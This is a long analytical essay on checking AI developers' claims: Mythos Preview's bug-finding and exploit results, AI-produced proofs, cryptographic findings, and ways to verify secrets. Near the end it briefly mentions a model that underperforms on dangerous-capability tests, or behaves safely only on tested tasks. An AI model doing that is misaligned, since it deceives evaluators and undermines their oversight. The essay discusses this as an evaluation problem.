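When Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of flaws, people had checked only a small part of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the other reports were equally good, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

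Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the suspected flaws, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe the rest. For some, it published hash commitments so that it could later prove it had the details in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. The 198 reports probably weren't a random sample, because Anthropic normally sent the most severe findings to human reviewers.

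Anthropic published the results of a larger check on May 22 in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

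The model had therefore overstated the severity of about 28% of the reported flaws in this group, and another 9% weren't real. That looks much worse than the 89% agreement in April, though the two samples may have differed in other ways. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate seems reasonable, but people had confirmed only 1,094 of those flaws.

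Anthropic also said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The partners know their own code best, but outsiders can't check the total because the findings are private, and companies may rate severity differently.

### What the UK's testers found

AISI was one of the few outside bodies that could run their own tests on Claude Mythos Preview and publish the results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that include capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

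AISI's other test was The Last Ones, its simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

With 3 successes in ten attempts, the success rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

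AISI tested a newer checkpoint in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If two models were equally good and each made ten attempts, one would still beat the other by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of a real improvement because no model had completed it before, including the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

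Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains how the two checkpoints confused the public debate. AISI's first results were for an early internal version, but Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one from April 7. Some skeptics argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5, which Epoch found was about right for the early version. For several weeks, the best independent evidence understated the capabilities of the model that partners were using.

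### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with its usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 internally, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, which brings the model's total to roughly 308, or 73% of the bugs fixed that month.

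Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. These ratings come from the people who have to fix the code, which makes them more reliable than the model's own ratings. But a high rating doesn't mean someone could break into Firefox with that bug alone. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test this, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past the browser's layers of defense. Mozilla also published a dozen of the detailed bug reports months earlier than usual so outsiders could judge their quality.

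It's harder to say how much of the jump was due to the model. Mozilla credits better models and much better techniques for using them. It had built its own harness and tested it with Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview arrived, and monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Anthropic notes that the 271 bugs were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had changed its harness between the two efforts and was probably scanning a lot more code. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to run both models in the same harness, on the same code and with the same budget.

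The best-known result on the other side comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, tells the story in his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Anthropic had offered access to open-source maintainers through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract, but weeks passed and he never received access. Someone with access eventually ran a scan and sent him the report.

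The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and decided that one was a real, low-severity flaw, one was an ordinary bug, and three weren't errors. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing," though he added that it might do much better on other code.

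The Mythos scan of curl seems likely to have missed quite a lot. This weakens the usual defense of Mythos, that little was left to find because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026 by November. In late May, he had expected the count to be around 30 at midyear, so roughly 50 probably came after the scan. Some of those flaws may be in newly written code, and other people may have searched for much longer.

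The curl result isn't a good general test of Mythos Preview, because it was one scan and Stenberg doesn't describe its prompts or budget. In November, a free scanning service from Anthropic reported 45 more security flaws in curl. Stenberg's team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs, partly because the team had recently tightened its definition of a security flaw. Stenberg wasn't sure which model the service used, but the overstated severity resembles what the security firms found in May.

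### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

In April, the security company AISLE tried to show that cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. It gave eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code along with some context or a hint. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. One fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler, and another partly explained it.

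Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test that gave the models less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each. It simply asked them to find the vulnerability, giving them either the whole file that contained it or only the right function (a short, self-contained piece of a program).

| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
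| The whole file (Semgrep) | No complete answers; GPT-5.4 was partly right in 2 of 8 runs | No complete answers; Qwen 3.6 Plus was mostly right in 1 of 8 runs |
| One function (Semgrep) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were partly right in all 8 runs | Opus 4.6 was completely right in 1 of 8 runs and mostly right in the other 7; Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time |
| One function with context or a hint (AISLE) | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |

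Semgrep concluded that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints," which is a little harsh given its own results. When shown only one function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually identified a good part of the problem, but they were much worse at finding it in a whole file.

AISLE's experiment can't show that cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview did. Many people drew that conclusion from the result, but Fort doesn't claim it. AISLE gave the models the code that contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview had to search whole projects for it, which is much of the work.

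A model that searches a whole project must also avoid flagging safe code. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw. A model that recognizes all 10 but also flags 10% of the safe functions will produce 999 false alarms, so only about one report in 100 will be real. After a critic raised this problem, AISLE gave six of its models a repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model wrongly reported that the code was still vulnerable. A freshly repaired function may be unusually likely to cause false alarms, but the results show why models need to be tested on safe code too.

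AISLE didn't test exploits either. It asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but none had the tools to build and test an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. A cheap model's ability to recognize a flaw on request therefore doesn't refute the argument for the restriction.

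Fort's best evidence is AISLE's own record. Since mid-2025, the company's system has used a range of models to find over 180 externally confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects. Fort argues that the choice of model matters less than the system around it, which narrows the search and filters out false alarms. The record shows that AI could find serious flaws in real software well before April 2026, but it doesn't show that the cheapest models could have found them.

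Semgrep's eight-run test also has limits. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of runs will miss it in all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ is 0.66). Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, before reporting the flaw they showcased. Semgrep couldn't run Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how often the model would have succeeded in eight attempts at the same file.

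### Evidence about exploits

In Anthropic's own experiment, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, supports the claim of a large jump. It scores how much control a model can gain with each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. These results are useful because the benchmark is fairly new and earlier models hadn't come close to its maximum score.

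Outsiders still can't check this result as thoroughly as the others. Epoch AI found complete records of the other models' runs online, but only summary results for the version of Mythos Preview that partners received. Anthropic also supported the benchmark's development, which is a reason to want the missing records, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% confidence interval: 1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, and Mythos Preview probably by more, though the intervals overlap slightly.

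Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. It found that 21 notable organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent that much on running them.

XBOW, which sells AI-based security testing, comes closest to comparing how well models find flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

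XBOW's chart exaggerates Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 because it shows odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds were about 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, which are success rates of roughly 92% and 88%. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview was weaker at judgment, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

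These results suggest that Mythos Preview was somewhat better than its competitors at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them. Epoch AI adds that the model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people time. The May review and the curl reports make the severity claim slightly less convincing.

### Was it protection or marketing?

Most people in this dispute had something to gain. Anthropic was selling access to Mythos Preview, and a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable. AISLE sells a system that works with many companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos marketing hype, is apparently an adviser to the company. These interests are good reasons to look closely at the evidence, but they don't show that anyone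 was wrong. AISLE did publish its full transcripts.

The argument that restricting the model protected the public has four premises:

1. Mythos Preview would have given attackers abilities they couldn't get from other models.
2. Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards that could prevent this.
3. Other companies would soon have similar models.
4. Defenders could use the delay to fix a significant number of flaws.

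The evidence that attackers would have gained something new is stronger for exploits than for finding flaws, where XBOW often got equal or better results from GPT-5.5 at a lower cost.

Anthropic's statements about safeguards are harder to assess. On June 2 it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic may have been close to finishing its safeguards on June 2. Fable 5 also blocked cybersecurity work that could serve either attackers or defenders, which is easier than telling the two apart, but it's still fair to ask what changed in a week.

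Anthropic was right that other companies would catch up. In June, it expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, only five months after the April announcement, solved a harder simulated network than the two on which AISI tested Mythos Preview. However, this is only one company, and OpenAI also restricts Astra's cybersecurity skills.

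Some defenders made better use of the delay than others. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in a month, with more than 100 people contributing code. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source projects by May 22, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but some maintainers had also asked it to slow down. Many volunteer projects can't fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favors defenders, provided that they can do this.

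Critics who call the announcement marketing argue that Anthropic benefited from the attention, which is clearly true. Stenberg called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt." Critics also argue that the model's abilities weren't unusual. AISLE's experiment and the curl scan give some support to this for finding flaws, but neither tested exploits, where the evidence suggests the model's abilities were unusual. Finally, critics argue that Anthropic made its claims in a form outsiders couldn't check. This was largely true in April and became less so over the following two months.

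Even if all these premises were true, they wouldn't show that marketing was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic would have received the publicity whether the danger was real or not. It also gave up about two months of general sales, although it could charge partners a high price, and the credits probably cost it less than their face value. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask whether the restriction made sense given what the model could do. The model's ability to produce exploits probably justified it. The "thousands" of flaws were a weaker argument, at least in April, because the number was an extrapolation and older models could find serious flaws too.

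### What wider access settled

The release of Fable 5 in June gave the public a Mythos-class model, and outsiders could finally test its general abilities in programming and science. They learned very little about its cybersecurity abilities because the safeguards blocked the relevant tests. The most informative changes were narrower: AISI got a newer checkpoint, XBOW and the ExploitBench team could compare the model with its competitors, and the security firms examined over a thousand of its reports.

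Together they established that the model could complete long attacks on weakly defended networks, that it was much better than earlier models at building exploits, and that it had found more than a thousand serious flaws in open-source software. Since October, many more security professionals have been able to apply for direct access. But the new tiers offer later models, and outsiders can't learn what Mythos Preview could do in April by testing Mythos 5.1.

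Outsiders still can't check several parts of the original announcement. They can't confirm that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser by April 7 until Anthropic identifies the flaws. They also can't count the partners' 10,000 findings themselves or know how many attacks an unrestricted release would have caused. Skeptics point out that the release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a disaster, but GPT-5.5 was much worse at building exploits than the restricted model.

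Outsiders could still get a fairly good idea of whether spending caused much of April's surge in discovered flaws. They could run Opus 4.6 on the April versions of the same projects, with a similar harness and the same budget, and count how many of the now-public flaws it finds. Carlini and colleagues describe their harness well enough to imitate, and at their prices, repeating the OpenBSD search would cost less than $20,000. If Opus 4.6 found most of the same flaws, spending probably did cause much of the surge. The experiment will be possible only as long as Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 available.

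## Which claims can be checked without access to the model?

People argued for months about Mythos Preview, a model that most of them couldn't run. But some results can be checked without running the model, because they are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, no matter who or what produced the answer. Similarly, Mozilla's engineers could confirm each of the Firefox bugs in their own code.

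### A counterexample anyone can compute

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed, at least near that point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, another polynomial map reverses the first one everywhere (Terence Tao's blog, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

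In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as very casual. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code that verifies the counterexample. One way to write it is as a map from x, y and z to three new numbers:

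- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker first computes the determinant by working out how each of u, v and w changes with each of x, y and z, then combining the nine results. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it almost instantly.

The checker then puts in two different points. For (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so:

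- u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it, because that would mean sending one point back to two places. The conjecture is therefore false for three variables. It is also false for more than three, since the map can leave the extra variables unchanged. The example doesn't settle the two-variable case.

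Tao noted that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The counterexample is easier to verify than to understand. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formulas (*Jacobian Conjecture*), but nobody has explained the coefficients, such as the 4 and the 3.

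### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

Most theorems can't be proved with a single example. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the permanent and the determinant. Each product in the permanent multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the permanent is the sum of all such products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

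A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid most of the work, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, at least for methods that only add and multiply. Testing methods one at a time can't prove this, because the claim covers every possible method.

Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, lists Claude as its only author, and comes with about 73,000 lines written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI posted its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) points out that no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when it came out. The lack of human review matters less because Lean had already checked every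 step, and it does that far more reliably than a referee.

But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Someone still has to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of assumptions, which Lean can print. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader would check how the file defines a "circuit," the sequence of additions and multiplications that computes a formula. If the definition accidentally let a circuit use each intermediate result only once, Lean would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem.

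The title of Anthropic's paper includes the words "over every field." A field is a system of arithmetic, and in some fields 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. 新智元 explains that the proof needs a different polynomial in those cases, and a reader should check that the formal statement uses one.

This is much less work than reading 73,000 lines, though it takes someone who knows the subject. Having two proofs also helps, because rival companies are less likely to have made the same mistake in their definitions. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. The theorem doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP. Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that a computer might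 still find a trick for permanents by working on the individual bits of the numbers.

None of this is possible until the company publishes the proof. In September, OpenAI told journalists that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Next Web noted that OpenAI hadn't published the proof, while Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted Lean proofs of closely related results that anyone could check. OpenAI later released its paper and Lean files. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim was narrower than the announced one, and OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the million-dollar prize for the problem.

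### Results that a program can confirm

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a large share of internet traffic. A public procedure generates several of its standard curves from numbers called seeds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and didn't explain where they came from. Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves it secretly knew how to break.

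In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

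To check an answer like this, someone runs the same generator from the same starting value and compares its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even trying all four billion values of a 32-bit clock would have only about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching a particular seed by accident. A match therefore settles where the seeds came from. It doesn't quite prove that the curves have no backdoor, because the NSA could have tried several starting times, but a clock would have given it far fewer options than a free choice of seed.

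HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, and is designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that researchers found with Mythos Preview. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, that would reduce the work of breaking it by far more than half, from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

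The attack comes with code that runs in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK. Anyone can run the code, check whether it recovers the secret key, and try signing messages with that key. HAWK's designers, who probably had the most reason to look for a mistake, withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Anthropic published another attack at the same time, against a version of the AES cipher with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10 to 14. It needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the victim's key, which would take about 1.3 million years to produce at a billion billion per second. Nobody can run the attack, so checking it means reading the analysis. According to Cryptography Engineering, its modest speedup over a 2013 attack might not survive once someone worked out all the details. I think the blog is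 right that checking is becoming the bottleneck, because models produce real results but are even better at producing results that only look real.

### What a correct result doesn't show

The map above disproves the Jacobian conjecture no matter who found it, so checking it doesn't show how much of the work Fable did. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Outsiders have to take this account on trust, along with the half hour Claude reportedly spent on the elliptic-curve seeds and the 60 hours and roughly $100,000 reported for the HAWK attack.

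Failed attempts are even harder to see. OpenAI says it used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or about 100 years of agent time, at a cost in the millions of dollars. In August it published solutions to ten open problems. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) puts their total cost at about $2,000. Failures on other problems wouldn't make the ten proofs less valid, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the model could help with an eleventh problem would need to know how many it failed to solve. Ding and colleagues list the selection of results from many attempts as one reason to distrust AI-written research.

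Lean doesn't check who had an idea first, either. Vidmar reports that two mathematicians recognized their own arguments, uncited, in OpenAI's ten proofs.

In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

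*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team couldn't access them. If both claims are true, the Copenhagen team's conversations couldn't have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. Two groups that search similar databases for similar systems may also find the same one independently. Mestre's main suspicion is that people steered the agents toward the right place. He can't show that they did, but Anthropic's answer doesn't address this suspicion, because people could have steered the agents without seeing anyone's transcripts.

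Other scientists can study the enzymes in the laboratory, though as of early October nobody knew what the system does. Those studies wouldn't show how much Claude did by itself. For that, scientists would need complete records, as with Astra's proof about primes. They would also need the Copenhagen team's dated notes to find out what the team knew and when. Cryptographic proofs, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), may eventually show which model produced an answer, but they wouldn't show who gave the model its ideas.

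### Proving you had a secret

A hash function makes it possible for a researcher to prove a finding's date without revealing the finding. It turns any document into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" produces a 64-character string that starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a period to the sentence produces a string that starts with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint, or to recover a document from its fingerprint except by guessing.

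Suppose a researcher discovers how to break RSA, a widely used encryption method, and wants to keep it quiet for a year.

1. The researcher writes the secret down. In the simplest case, the document contains just the word "RSA."
2. The researcher adds a long random value to the document.
3. The researcher computes the fingerprint of the whole document and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
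4. A year later, the researcher publishes the document, including the random value.
5. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again. If it matches, the document existed unchanged a year earlier.

The random value prevents people from guessing a short secret. Without it, an attacker could compute the fingerprints of "RSA," "AES" and the names of a few dozen other methods, then see which one matched. If the random value is 128 bits long, the attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values for each name. A ten-page technical report would be hard to guess even without it.

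Anthropic's April 2026 technical post included hash commitments for some of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. These commitments can prove that Anthropic had the details by then, but not that a flaw is real or serious, or that the model found it rather than a person. Because they cover only some of the flaws, they support only a small part of the claim about thousands of flaws.

A company could also abuse commitments by publishing fingerprints for ten contradictory predictions and later revealing only the correct one. Outsiders can check for this by asking how many commitments the company made and whether it has opened all of them.

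### Proving that the secret works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden finding passes a particular test. In the usual illustration, you want to convince a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, are different colors, without revealing which is red. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

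Computers can do something similar for any claim that a program could check if it had the secret. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, describes how Google used the method in March 2026. Google claimed to have a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with only 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Experts had estimated at least 20 times as many. Google thought publishing the algorithm carried too high a risk of misuse, so it published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

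A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that the proof was flawed. The team could use the same method to "prove" false claims, such as that an algorithm could break the encryption without any Toffoli gates, one of the basic operations it would need. The original proof therefore hadn't established Google's claim, though the claim could still be true. Google's researchers corrected the flaw in mid-April. As with Lean, someone has to check that the statement the computer verifies matches the company's claim. Google's secrecy didn't accomplish much, since the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, according to Bischoff.

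A simpler way to test a practical attack is for a skeptic to generate a new key and challenge the company to break it. If the company returns the secret half of the key, it has shown that it can break the key, and it hasn't had to reveal how. This doesn't work for an attack that would take a thousand years to run.

### The December 5 statement

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5 used none of these methods. According to the statement, researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

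On November 28, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to doubt speculation that AI companies were withholding cryptography results too dangerous to publish. A week later, two of these companies said they were withholding at least some such results.

| What the companies say | What the public can check |
|---|---|
| They found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Only that US agencies also say AI companies disclosed such discoveries |
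| The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption | Little: cryptographers can keep testing the standards, but not with the hidden methods |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Three US agencies agree there is no "immediate and widespread threat," but have published no evidence |
| They will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | Partly, by looking at the encryption that their public servers offer |

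The government's confirmation is some evidence, since the NSA has excellent cryptographers and no obvious reason to promote AI companies, but it hasn't been very clear. On December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on the same day the NSA and two other agencies said the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers can't tell without knowing which algorithm is affected.

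Publication lets outsiders check a discovery, as another one from the same week shows. On November 30, Anthropic released a theoretical attack on some of the lattice cryptography used in quantum-resistant encryption. Independent cryptographers quickly judged that it wasn't practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. Nobody outside the companies and the government can assess the secret weaknesses in this way.

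The companies have a good reason to say so little. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, and even the name of a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess and fix the problem (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography became strong through decades of open study and attempted attacks, and nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few companies.

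That argument mattered because the NSA had reportedly asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking codes. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes this. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, which her article discloses. Her point that adversaries can make the same discoveries also seems right, given that two companies apparently found weaknesses separately within months.

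Her case for independent review is harder to reconcile with the joint statement, which cites her but mentions no outside cryptographers. The companies could let a few outside cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and publish their conclusions about how serious the weaknesses are. A zero-knowledge proof would be more awkward because it would hide the companies' method but still require them to say what they could break. A hash commitment with a random value wouldn't reveal even that. The companies could publish one now and open it once most systems have switched to the new standards, so that everyone could see what they had known in December 2026.

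## Can a closed model be tested without either side revealing its secrets?

Getting a test score requires both the model and the questions. When the model is closed and the test is private, these belong to different organizations, and each has good reasons not to share its part with the other.

An evaluator keeps its questions secret mainly so that they don't end up in training data and contaminate the test. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or to behave safely only on the tested tasks. The developer, in turn, wants to protect its weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective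 external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

The evaluator usually risks exposing its questions, because it sends them through an API to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. That's why ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 preview on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back its fully private set. An evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, which is easy with open weights. But Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark.

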